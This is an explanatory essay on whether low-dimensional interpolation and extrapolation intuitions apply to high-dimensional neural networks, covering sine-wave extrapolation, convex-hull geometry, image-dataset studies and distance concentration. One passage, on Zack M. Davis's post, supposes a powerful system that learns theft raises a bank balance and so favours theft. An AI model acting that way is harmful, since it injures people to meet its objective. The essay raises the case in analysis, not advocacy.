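# Do low-dimensional intuitions about generalisation hold for high-dimensional neural networks?

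## The curve-fitting picture and the argument built on it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training sets the constants so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The aim is for the network to generalise, which means giving correct or sensible outputs on inputs that were not among the examples. People often reason about this with a picture from school mathematics, in which a curve fitted to dots on a page is reliable between the dots and unreliable beyond the last one. The curve has a single input coordinate, whereas a small greyscale photograph has hundreds, and the networks behind chatbots work with lists of thousands of numbers. The picture combines several assumptions, and some could hold with that many coordinates while others fail.

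### A network fitted to a stretch of a sine wave

On 10 October 2021, a writer under the pseudonym lsusr published *The Extrapolation Problem* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. The post is built around one plot, which shows a true curve, the training points and a network's output. The output follows the curve where there are training points and departs from it where there are none. A person would see the pattern at a glance, lsusr remarks.

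Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, had already run a sine-wave version of the experiment. They sampled sin x between −5 and 5, about one and a half periods, left a gap in the data between −1 and 1, and trained a small network of 512 units on the samples in 21 independent runs. The network learned the training points, but outside the sampled range its output did not oscillate. With one common activation function it continued along a straight line, and with another it levelled out to a constant. The networks also filled the gap in the middle in what Ziyin and colleagues call a naive way, but this matters little because the sine is nearly straight between −1 and 1. A straight line across the gap would be off by at most about 0.06.

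Newer designs have the same trouble. *FAN* (2024) compared ordinary multilayer networks, transformers (the design behind large language models) and KANs, a more recent type, on periodic functions of a single number, and all did poorly outside the training range. *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transformers on sequences that combine two repeating patterns. The models learned the combinations in the training data but failed on periods beyond the training range and on combinations removed from the middle of it. Larger models and denser data helped only slightly with periods beyond the range, and more with the removed combinations.

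### What the network is

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, calls deep learning "a powerful curve-fitting technology", which is a fair description of the mechanics. The training data are pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Someone picks a measure of error, such as the average squared difference between actual and desired outputs, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to the constants to reduce it. Generalisation is usually measured by the error on test data, which are further pairs that the algorithm never uses. An input can be one number, as with the sine wave, or a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a list of 784 brightness values. A network that labels such pictures is a function of 784 variables, and 784 is the ambient dimension of its inputs.

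Between input and output the network alternates two kinds of step. It multiplies and adds, using its constants, and then it passes each result through a fixed "activation function". The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone: max(0, z). With one input and a single layer of 512 such units, the whole network is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{512} a_j \max(0,\, w_j x + b_j).$$

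Each term in the sum is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping straight line on the other. A sum of 512 such terms has at most 512 kinks and is straight between them, so the function consists of at most 513 straight segments joined end to end. Three units are enough to make a tent. For example, max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there.

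More layers give more segments, but the network remains piecewise linear because composing piecewise-linear functions produces another one. With many inputs, the segments become flat-sided regions of the input space, and the network is linear within each region. This holds for plain ReLU networks, but a commenter in a discussion of the post *deep learning is function approximation* pointed out that transformers are not piecewise linear, because self-attention multiplies together quantities computed from the input.

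Tents also illustrate the idea behind the universal approximation theorems. With enough narrow tents side by side, at suitable heights, their sum can match any continuous curve over a finite interval as closely as desired. More generally, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some sufficiently wide network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region.

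That restriction to a bounded region is necessary for ReLU networks. A ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its last kink. If that line slopes, its distance from sin x grows without limit, and if it is level, it misses either the crests or the troughs by at least 1. Over the whole number line, therefore, no ReLU network of any width has a smaller maximum error on sin x than a network that always outputs zero. Ziyin and colleagues proved that, for any depth and any number of inputs, a ReLU network approaches a linear function far enough out in any direction, while a network with the smoother tanh activation approaches a constant.

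One reader of *The Extrapolation Problem* objected that networks are universal approximators, so they can approximate whatever function does the extrapolating. Another replied that a universal approximation theorem has to hold for every target function, whereas extrapolation means guessing a particular one. Two functions that agree from −5 to 5 and differ elsewhere produce identical training data within that range. A third, who identified themselves as a professor of machine learning, added that the theorems assume a bounded domain, "which basically means it is about interpolation". The first reader also made a better argument, that a network could approximate the procedure that takes in partial data and returns a continuation, and might learn good assumptions for doing so from extensive earlier training. The input would then be a partial dataset rather than a number x, and the bounded region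 would be in the space of datasets.

### Two things called interpolation

The professor's comment uses "interpolation" in its geometric sense, to mean predicting at a point that lies between the training points. With one input variable, "between" means anywhere from the smallest training input to the largest. With more variables, it usually means inside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In the plane, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Extrapolation is prediction outside the convex hull.

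In a second usage, a function "interpolates the data" when it passes through every training point, so that its training error is zero, regardless of where the new input lies. Fernández-Villaverde (2025) uses this sense in *Deep Learning in Economics* when he describes deep networks as finding the most regular function that interpolates the data. Freeborn uses both senses within a few pages, defining the "interpolation threshold" as the network size at which training error first reaches zero, but also saying that a system "interpolates" when it predicts successfully inside the envelope of its training data. "Exact fitting" is a less ambiguous name for zero training error.

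Either kind of interpolation can occur without the other. A straight line fitted to a noisy cloud of points may touch none of them, yet using it to predict a value in the middle of the cloud is still interpolation in the geometric sense. A network can fit all of its training points exactly and still receive only new inputs that lie outside their convex hull. So "deep networks interpolate" may be true if it means that they fit their training data exactly, but false if it means that new inputs lie within the hull of that data. An argument that infers the second claim from the first is therefore invalid.

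Even the geometric sense is often left imprecise. lsusr defines the "interpolation zone" as the bounded region to which the training data are confined, without choosing between the convex hull, a box around the data and any other bounded shape. The hull and the box coincide on a line but not in more dimensions. Whether an input falls inside the region also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Freeborn retells an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers and gave nonsense on odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so this would be a failure of interpolation. But if the network receives the numbers as binary digits, the last digit is zero throughout training, so every odd number falls outside the region on any definition.

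Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, trained a plain network on the first 70 per cent of a sine wave with 24 cycles. When the input was an ordinary number, the network could not even fit the training stretch. When the same input was a string of binary digits, it fitted that stretch and continued the wave through the remaining 30 per cent. The continuation stops at the end of the preset range and gets worse at some other cycle counts, and Powell and colleagues do not explain why the method works. They require every digit to have taken both values somewhere in training, so each digit of a new input stays within its training range. The input as a whole is still outside the convex hull of the training inputs, because a string of binary digits is a corner of a cube and no corner is a weighted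 average of other corners. For the same reason, a new input from the middle of the training stretch is also outside the hull, unless its exact string of digits appeared in training.

### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the reasoning that people draw from the curve on the page comes to four premises:

1. Most new inputs lie between training inputs.
2. A new input has near neighbours in the training data, and nearness predicts the answer.
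3. A function flexible enough to hit every noisy training point goes wrong between the points.
4. Beyond the data the function carries on by its own formula, and is usually wrong.

All four are sound in the low-dimensional curve-fitting picture. It helps to see why in each case, because the same reasons may or may not hold for high-dimensional networks.

For the first, suppose 999 training inputs and one new input come from the same source. If all 1,000 are sorted from smallest to largest, the new input is equally likely to be in any position. It lies outside the training range only if it is first or last, so the chance of that is 1 in 500. This holds for any source, as long as there are no ties.

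The second premise depends on the training points being close together. If 1,001 training inputs are spaced evenly from −5 to 5, they sit 0.01 apart, so no new input in that range is more than 0.005 from a neighbour. Because the slope of a sine wave never exceeds 1, copying the neighbour's answer gives an error of at most 0.005, and the choice of fitted function hardly matters. The hole that Ziyin and colleagues left in their data shows that this premise is separate from the first, because an input of 0 is between the training points but has none within a distance of 1.

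The third premise is the warning against overfitting taught in every statistics course. For example, if a function is zero everywhere and we measure it at the whole numbers from −5 to 5, noise might raise the middle measurement to 1 and leave the other ten correct. Exactly one polynomial of degree ten or less passes through all eleven points. At 4.5, far from the noisy point and between two correct ones, its value is about 4.9. Textbooks explain this with the bias–variance tradeoff, which Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* describes as part of the classical picture. A richer family of functions contains a better approximation to the truth, but more data are needed to find it, and with too little data the chosen function follows the noise. Total error is therefore lowest at an intermediate richness. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and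 Doursat used the tradeoff to argue that general-purpose networks would not solve hard perception problems unless people built the important properties in by hand. According to Windows on Theory, they were, in hindsight, completely wrong.

The same polynomial illustrates the fourth premise. At x = 6, one step past the last data point, it has fallen to −462. A ReLU network would continue in a straight line and a tanh network would flatten out. Those behaviours are less extreme, but in each case the form of the function determines its values beyond the data, regardless of the true function.

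Together, the premises imply that a network's reliability depends on where an input lies relative to the training data. The first two imply good results inside the region the data covers, the third adds a condition, and the fourth removes the expectation of good results outside that region. The forum post *alignment as function fitting* makes the whole argument. It starts with the ways a straight-line fit can mislead and concludes that many AI alignment problems come down to extrapolating outside the training data, which it considers equally a problem for linear regression and complex AI models.

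### Three claims about large networks

Much of the public argument about what networks can do comes down to three claims. Claim A is that networks only interpolate and so fail on anything new. lsusr holds a strong form of it, arguing that today's networks cannot generalise outside the interpolation zone and that no amount of data or computing power will change this, since more data only widens the zone. As a test, lsusr predicts that GPT-style models will never work out the transistor from pre-1930 sources. Powell and colleagues state flatly that "Neural networks are interpolators, not extrapolators" in the opening lines of a paper about a network that continues a sine wave. Freeborn calls the general view a "prevailing folk-theory". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a looser version of the claim in early 2026, in remarks excerpted in *podcast jeremy howard is bearish on llms*. He said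 that language models only pretend to be intelligent, and that this makes no practical difference inside the region where the pretence works but becomes obvious outside it.

Claim A needs the fourth premise and also the assumption, which its defenders rarely state, that "new" means "outside the region of the training data". In the ordinary sense, a photograph taken this morning is new to a network trained last year, and so is a sentence nobody has written before. Whether such inputs fall outside the region of the training data depends on how that region is defined.

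Claim B's answer to that question is that practically everything falls outside. According to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, holds that "in high dimensions, everything is extrapolation", so it is specious to describe networks as interpolating. LeCun wrote the paper behind the slogan with Randall Balestriero and Jérôme Pesenti. On this view, the first premise is false and the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation serves no purpose. B also casts doubt on the fourth premise. If nearly every test image lies outside the hull, and functions are usually wrong there, then image classifiers should fail on nearly every test image, but they don't. Someone who accepts B's geometry has to either give up the fourth premise or restate it for a region other than the hull. François Chollet, also an AI researcher, does the latter. He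 looks for the region in a curved surface on which natural data lie, and which has fewer dimensions than the space around it.

Claim C is that one can predict how a large network will behave on new inputs by continuing the trend of its training data. The best-known similar argument is Zack M. Davis's satirical post *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (2024), whose narrator writes "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators" instead of "neural network". Davis argues that training fits a function to input–output pairs and that "the model is the dataset", rejecting the idea that training resembles raising an animal that may turn on its owner. The post also repeats a saying among engineers that anyone surprised by a network's behaviour has not looked closely enough at the training data. In a later comment, Davis restated this as advice to think about "how the model's outputs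 interpolate the training data".

Davis's argument is more careful than Claim C as it stands. Davis grants that a function approximator could in principle implement an agent, and does not assume that foreseeable behaviour is safe. If a powerful system learns to predict which actions raise a bank balance, and theft raises it, the system will favour theft, even though the approximation is generalising as expected. Davis also reports that the third premise misled people. They expected a network with more constants than examples to produce nonsense between the examples, but the opposite happened for sufficiently large networks.

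Claims A and C can both be true. Outside its training data, a ReLU network is wrong about the sine wave but perfectly predictable, because it continues in a straight line. But a person looking at the training points sees a wave, and would wrongly predict the network's output by continuing it. So C needs an account of which continuation the network will produce. A commenter under Davis's post illustrated this with two examples. In the first, the output is 1 or 0 depending on whether a few fixed positions in a string of bits contain an odd or even number of ones, with a little noise added. A tiny circuit can compute this rule, but networks are extremely bad at learning it. The second is predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, which people had failed to solve despite decades of effort, but which networks learn. The commenter asked for a notion of simplicity that would classify the first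 problem as complicated and the second as simple, and argued that without one the theory of curve fitting predicts nothing about new inputs.

Davis answered a different critic by suggesting that the two were addressing different readers, some of whom had not yet opened a textbook. Another commenter in the thread raised an objection that is especially relevant to those readers. This commenter wrote that the phrase "function approximator" will make most people imagine "fitting a polynomial to a set of datapoints in R^2" (the plane), and that deep learning differs from that example in many ways. The commenter added that a best-fit polynomial with seven billion coefficients would not give a good result.

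## Whether new inputs lie between the training inputs

When each input is a single number, a new input from the same source as 999 training inputs has a 1 in 500 chance of falling outside their range. For photographs made of thousands of brightness values, the equivalent of that range is the convex hull of the training photographs, and a new photograph almost never lies inside it. So the premise that most new inputs lie between training inputs is false for images, at least when "between" means inside the hull. The implications of this are more disputed.

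### How to check whether a point is inside

Nobody can draw a hull in 784 dimensions, but checking a single point against it is routine. If the training inputs are $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the new input is $z$, then $z$ is inside the hull when there are weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ such that

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

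Testing whether a point is inside the hull is a linear programming problem, because it means searching for weights that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. The point is inside if such weights exist and outside if they don't. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) use this test in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* and note that it is far easier than working out the faces of the hull.

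If a new point is outside, it lies further in some direction than every training point. Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new point is (0.9, 0.9). Each of its coordinates is within the range of the training data. But its coordinates add up to 1.8, and no training point's coordinates add up to more than 1, so the new point lies further along the diagonal than all of them and no weighted average of them equals it.

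A point is inside only if there is no direction in which it lies farther out than every training input. A line has only two directions, but a 100-dimensional space has an enormous number of very different ones, and lying farther out in any one of them puts the point outside.

A new point can also fall outside the hull for a trivial reason. If there are fewer training points than dimensions, the hull is flat, like a triangle in a room, and Barbiero and colleagues point out that a new point will almost never land exactly on it. This doesn't explain the image results below, because those datasets contain more images than there are numbers in each image.

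### A worked case in 100 dimensions

Suppose every input is a list of 100 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. How many training points does it take to enclose the centre, where all 100 numbers are zero? J. G. Wendel found the exact answer in the 1960s for any distribution that is symmetric about the centre, apart from degenerate cases. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, give the chance for N points in d dimensions as

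$$p = \sum_{k=d}^{N-1} \binom{N-1}{k}\, 2^{-(N-1)}.$$

This is the same as the chance of getting at least d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 200 points in 100 dimensions, it is the chance of at least 100 heads in 199 tosses, which is exactly one half. The chance rises sharply around 200 points, from about 2 in 100,000 with 150 points to above 99.9 per cent with 250.

Two hundred points is very few, but this doesn't show that high dimensions are harmless, because new inputs lie far from the centre. The square of each coordinate averages 1, so the squared distance of a new point from the centre averages 100, and the distance itself is nearly always between 8 and 12.

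A new point at distance 10 from the centre is outside the hull if no training point gets that far in the same direction. Each training point's position along that direction again follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the chance that it exceeds 10 is about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. With a million training points, the chance that any of them gets that far is less than 1 in 10¹⁷. N has to be at least 7 × 10²² for an even chance of enclosing the new point.

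That is a lower limit, because it is calculated from only one direction. Hayakawa and colleagues proved that, for any distribution, the true number is at most 6d + 2 times the limit calculated from the direction in which the point sticks out most. Here, the true number is therefore between 7 × 10²² and 4 × 10²⁵.

The number of training points needed to enclose a new point depends heavily on the distribution as well as the dimension. For points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, an asymptotic formula in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) gives about 10⁹³ training points for an even chance that a new point lies in their convex hull. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid show in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that if the training points are random corners of a d-dimensional cube, about 1.213ᵈ of them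 are enough to enclose most of the cube's volume, or about 240 million in 100 dimensions. But if the new point is itself a random corner, it lies outside the hull unless the training set already contains it.

### A theorem about a different event

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) made this geometry famous among AI researchers. Its first version appeared on 18 October 2021, eight days after lsusr's post about the sine wave. The paper opens with a theorem credited to Bárány and Füredi (1988). As Balestriero and colleagues state it, the theorem assumes that the training points and the new point come from the normal distribution described above. As d grows, the chance that the new point is inside the hull then tends to 1 if N is greater than $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if N is smaller.

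The claim about tending to 1 is false. In 100 dimensions, $2^{d/2}/d$ is about 10¹³ training inputs, which is billions of times too few to enclose a typical new point.

Bárány and Füredi studied N points drawn uniformly at random from a ball, and proved when all of them are likely to be corners of their own hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the others. This is nearly certain when N is slightly below $2^{d/2}$, and nearly impossible once N is above it by a little more than a factor of $d^{3/4}$. Whether a new point lies inside the hull is a different question. Their event fails if the other points enclose just one of the N points, and the most likely one is the point closest to the centre. Among $2^{d/2}$ points in a ball of radius 1, that point is typically about 0.71 from the centre. A new point isn't selected for being close to the centre, and in 100 dimensions half of all new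 points are more than 0.99 from it, where they are far harder to enclose.

The mistake makes the paper's case look weaker than it is. The argument relies on the part of the theorem that says a new point is almost surely outside when N is small. That part remains true and, with the mistake corrected, applies to far larger datasets. Later in the paper, Balestriero and colleagues quote an exact formula by Kabluchko and Zaporozhets (2020) that does concern a single new normally distributed point.

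### Synthetic data and the one-dimensional curve

Balestriero and colleagues first experimented with artificial data, which they could sample repeatedly. For each dimension and training set size, they ran 500,000 trials and counted how often a new point was inside the hull. According to Laura Ruis, who reproduced these experiments in a blog post with the same title as the paper, a new point from normally distributed data has a 50% chance of being inside the hull with about 10 training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven.

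Photographs that people take may have low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few variables are enough to describe them, but this may not keep new ones inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested an extreme case, data on a one-dimensional curve that winds through a higher-dimensional space. They report that, to keep new points inside the hull, the training set still had to grow exponentially with the dimension of the space.

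A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee interpolation. A circle in the plane, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number, the angle, specifies each point on it. Yet no point on the circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training points, even if there are a billion of them.

The exponential growth is more doubtful. The paper describes its curve as a walk around a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle or tetrahedron. If the walk follows the straight edges, as this suggests, a point on one edge is a weighted average only of points on the same edge. It is therefore inside the hull as soon as there is a training point on either side of it along that edge, and about four training points per edge give even odds of this. A simplex in 100 dimensions has 101 corners, so a walk that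 visits each corner once and returns to the start needs fewer than 400 training points for even odds, and this number grows linearly with dimension. The plots that Ruis reproduced cover only two to seven dimensions, where linear and exponential growth can look alike on a logarithmic axis. Ruis used smooth random curves in place of the walk, with only 100 trials per setting, and found much the same pattern as in the paper. The number of training points needed depends heavily on the shape of the curve, ranging from a few hundred for the straight-edged walk to infinitely many for the circle.

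A third experiment placed normally distributed data in a flat four-dimensional subspace and then increased the dimension of the surrounding space. The number of training points required did not change. A pixel that is black in every image, for example, adds a dimension but does not make new images any less likely to fall inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the number required depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. For a curved surface, this can be far larger than the intrinsic dimension. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, but the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a two-dimensional plane.

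### Photographs and learned representations

For real images, Balestriero and colleagues used three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 numbers each), CIFAR (small colour photographs, 3,072 numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 150,528 numbers). They tested only reduced versions of the images, either a central patch that they gradually enlarged or a smoothed copy shrunk to a few pixels. In both cases the share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as the number of pixels rose, and was negligible well below full image size. The largest patches had 147 numbers, which is 19 per cent of an MNIST image and less than 1 per cent of an ImageNet one.

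Testing only the central patch of an image can show that the whole image lies outside the hull. If an image is a weighted average of training images, its central patch is an average of their central patches with the same weights. So if the patch lies outside the hull of the training patches, the whole image lies outside the hull of the training images, though an image outside the hull can still have a patch inside.

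The share fell at different speeds for the three datasets, which Balestriero and colleagues again attribute to the flat subspace. They counted the directions needed to account for 90 to 99 per cent of the variation in patches of a given size, and found that MNIST needs the most and ImageNet the fewest.

They then repeated the test on learned representations, since a network might rearrange its inputs so that new ones fall between old ones. They used the activations of ResNet18, a common image classifier, both with its initial random parameters and after training on ImageNet. For comparison, they took randomly weighted sums of the raw pixels. Each time they kept 10, 20 or 30 coordinates. The table shows the percentage of test images inside the hull.

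| Dataset | Representation | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random mix of pixels | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | Untrained ResNet18 | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST | Trained ResNet18 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | Random mix of pixels | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR | Untrained ResNet18 | 88 | 23 | 0 |
| CIFAR | Trained ResNet18 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Random mix of pixels | 81 | 48 | 22 |
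| ImageNet | Untrained ResNet18 | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet | Trained ResNet18 | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Even with a million training images, only 1 per cent of ImageNet test images lie inside the convex hull of the training images when both are described by 30 coordinates of the trained network. Adding the remaining coordinates can only lower that share. Training did not bring more test images inside the hull, since 22 per cent lie inside when the 30 coordinates are random mixes of pixels instead. On MNIST, the trained network's share is higher than the share for random mixes of pixels, but it is 14 per cent with a spread of 12 percentage points.

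Balestriero and colleagues also show why pictures of data give the opposite impression. They used eight popular visualisation methods to project all the corners of an eight-dimensional cube into two dimensions. In every plot, many of the points appear to be surrounded by others, although each corner of the cube is outside the hull of the rest. The impression from such a plot that a dataset leaves little room for extrapolation is a product of the projection.

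### How far outside the images lie

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2020), a workshop paper, had already reported the central finding that most test images in standard datasets are outside the hull. A longer version from January 2021 reports that all test images are outside it for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR. This is true of the pixels and also of a 64-number representation near the output of a trained network.

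Yousefzadeh took the 64-number result as evidence against networks learning a low-dimensional surface on which they interpolate, saying there was "no trace" of one. This does not follow because, as the circle shows, points can lie between their neighbours along a curved surface and still be outside the hull of all the others. Finding out whether learned representations contain such a surface needs a different test.

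Yousefzadeh also measured how far the test images lie outside the hull. In CIFAR-10, the hull's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of its points, is 13,621 units of pixel distance. A typical pair of training images is 4,838 apart, and the test image furthest from the hull is about 3,500 away from it. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that the distances to the hull range from 1 to 27 per cent of its diameter. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels within the images, the test images were much further from the hull, so real test images are closer to it than the dimension alone would suggest.

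Yousefzadeh and Mollick then replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point on the hull. A network that classified more than 90 per cent of the original images correctly classified only 33 per cent of the replacements correctly. Points on the surface of the hull count as interpolation, so the network did much worse when it interpolated than when it extrapolated, which is the reverse of the usual expectation. But the lower accuracy may not be due to interpolation, because each replacement is a blend of training images (26 in one case) and loses much of the object in the picture. Yousefzadeh and Mollick say that people would struggle to recognise the blends too.

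### From the geometry to "everything is extrapolation"

The argument from the geometry to LeCun's slogan, which is Claim B, goes as follows:

1. A network interpolates when the new input is inside the convex hull of its training data, and extrapolates otherwise.
2. In more than about 100 dimensions, with any amount of data that people can realistically collect, almost every new input is outside the hull.
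3. So networks extrapolate on almost every new input.
4. Many networks are nevertheless very accurate on new inputs.
5. So extrapolation is not a sign that a network will fail, and being inside the hull is not what makes it succeed.
6. So it is specious to say that networks interpolate.

The second step is well supported for images, but it does not hold for all high-dimensional data, because data can lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace or along a path like the straight-edged walk.

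The fifth step is enough to refute the most literal version of the curve-fitting picture, in which networks work inside the hull and fail outside it. It is weaker evidence about whether the hull matters at all. If nearly every test image is outside the hull, there are almost none inside to compare them with, and Balestriero and colleagues do not compare accuracy between the two groups. Barbiero and colleagues examined 109 datasets, some with as few as two input variables, and found the distinction between inside and outside useful for assessing how well models generalise. They say that in most practical cases, predictions outside the hull are harder. The curve-fitting picture may therefore still be useful for data with few input variables, such as a spreadsheet with five columns.

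The sixth step does not follow without the further assumption that "between the training inputs" can only mean inside their hull. The paper does not draw this conclusion, and it ends with the hope that geometric definitions of interpolation can be found that do correspond to generalisation. Freeborn thinks that both sides are probably right, and that most predictions are extrapolation when judged by the hull but close to interpolation along the surface on which natural data are thought to lie.

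### Hulls, boxes and distances

Many critics think the hull was a poor choice of region. Gui Miotto, in reading notes on the paper, correctly objects that it is too strict, because one extreme pixel is enough to put an image outside. If the top-left pixel is black in every training image, a digit with a faint grey speck in that corner is outside the hull, even though people could still read it easily.

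But images end up outside the hull mainly because of how their pixel values combine, not because individual pixels are extreme. A point is inside the training data's bounding box if each of its coordinates is within the range of the training data. With a million training points, the chance that a new point is the highest or lowest in a given coordinate is about 2 in a million. With 100 coordinates, the chance that this happens in at least one of them is at most about 1 in 5,000. So a new point in the 100-dimensional example is almost certainly inside the box, even though it is almost certainly outside the hull. Like the point (0.9, 0.9) outside the triangle, it is outside only because of its combination of coordinates.

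Whether the premise is true therefore depends on which region one picks, so lsusr's loosely defined "interpolation zone" has no definite meaning in high dimensions. Neither the box nor the hull is a good guide to accuracy. In a large set of colour photographs, almost every pixel is dark in some image and bright in another, so the box contains nearly every possible picture, including random static. The hull excludes ordinary test photographs that a network classifies correctly, as well as medical scans unrelated to its training data. Yousefzadeh and Mollick mention an object classifier that labels a scan of a liver as a truck with 100 per cent confidence. They sensibly propose to separate extrapolation within the scope of the training data from extrapolation beyond it, but they do not give a precise way to find where the scope ends.

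Miotto suggests measuring an input's distance to the hull instead of asking only whether it is inside. Some evidence supports this. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite experiments by Webb and colleagues (2020) on simple visual analogies, in which networks tended to do worse the further the inputs were from the hull. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, again found that every CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull in the 64-number representation, but most were relatively close to it. Images that were hard to classify tended to be further from the hull and closer to the border between two classes.

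Similarity to the training data can also be measured without using the hull. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's parameters affect its outputs on both in the same way, so that learning about one also teaches the network about the other. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits did fairly well on seven of the ten printed digits and poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher where the printed digits were more similar to the training data by this measure. Anyone arguing that "everything is extrapolation" would need to rule out this kind of result, although this one is only a correlation in one small experiment.

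The distance has to be measured in a suitable space, though. The CIFAR-10 test images furthest from the hull in pixel space are mostly those with large areas of pure white or black, whereas those furthest from it in the learned representation look unlike the training images. Yousefzadeh points out that moving a cat across a photograph, or changing the background, can move the image a long way in pixel space without changing the correct label.

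## What nearness means in high dimensions

The second premise of the curve-fitting argument is that a new input has near neighbours in the training data whose answers predict its own. This could be true even though new inputs lie outside the convex hull, because a point just outside the hull can be right beside a training input. But when data are spread evenly over many dimensions, every training input is far from a new one, and at about the same distance.

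### Lengths, distances and angles

Suppose the normally distributed points from the earlier example have 1,000 coordinates instead of 100, each still with a standard deviation of 1. A point's average squared length again equals the number of coordinates, now 1,000. The square of each coordinate has a variance of 2, so the squared length has a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. The length itself is therefore about 31.6, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

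The distance between two points works the same way. Their difference in each coordinate has a variance of 2, so the squared distance averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. The distance is therefore about 44.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.

The cosine of the angle between two points, as seen from the centre, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their distances from the centre. The sum averages zero and is typically about 32 in either direction, while the product of the distances is about 1,000, so the cosine is typically about 0.03 in either direction. The angle is therefore typically about 2 degrees from a right angle, and within 4 degrees of one for about 95 per cent of pairs. This agrees with the typical distance of 44.7 between points, since by Pythagoras that is the distance between the ends of two perpendicular lines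 of length 31.6 drawn from the centre.

| Dimensions | Length | Distance between two points | Angle between two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 1.0 | 90° ± 39° |
| 100 | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 14.1 ± 1.0 | 90° ± 6° |
| 1,000 | 31.6 ± 0.7 | 44.7 ± 1.0 | 90° ± 2° |

As dimensions are added, the distances between random points grow but their spread hardly changes, so the differences between distances become small relative to the distances themselves. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between normally distributed points. In 300 dimensions, most are around 25 and none is below 20.

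With a million training points in 1,000 dimensions, the one nearest to a typical new point is about 40.5 away and the farthest is about 49 away. A little noise can therefore change which point is nearest. Some points also become the nearest neighbour of many others just because they are slightly closer to the centre. A point of length 30 is about 43.6 from a typical point in any direction, instead of the usual 44.7. *Prediction hubs* calls such points "nuisance hubs" and warns that they need not be close to their neighbours in any meaningful sense.

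### Why volume gathers near the surface

Shrinking a solid shape by 1 per cent in every direction multiplies its volume by 0.99 for each dimension. In three dimensions, 97 per cent of the volume is left. In 1,000 dimensions, only about 0.004 per cent is left (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), so practically all of the volume was in the outer 1 per cent. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) compare this to peeling an orange and finding almost nothing left.

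This is also why normally distributed points lie far from the centre, even though the density is highest there. The volume at distance r from the centre grows in proportion to r⁹⁹⁹, while the density falls in proportion to $e^{-r^2/2}$. Their product is largest at r = √999 ≈ 31.6. Beyond that distance, the density falls faster than the volume grows.

### The curse of dimensionality

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "curse of dimensionality" in 1961 for the exponential growth of volume with dimension. In the standard example, given by Bandeira and colleagues, about 100 evenly spaced points cover a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.01, but a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs 10¹⁰ points for the same spacing.

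*When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) applied the idea to database searches for similar items. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of data points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1 if the spread of the distances vanishes relative to their average as the dimension rises. In a simulation of a million points spread evenly through a cube, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

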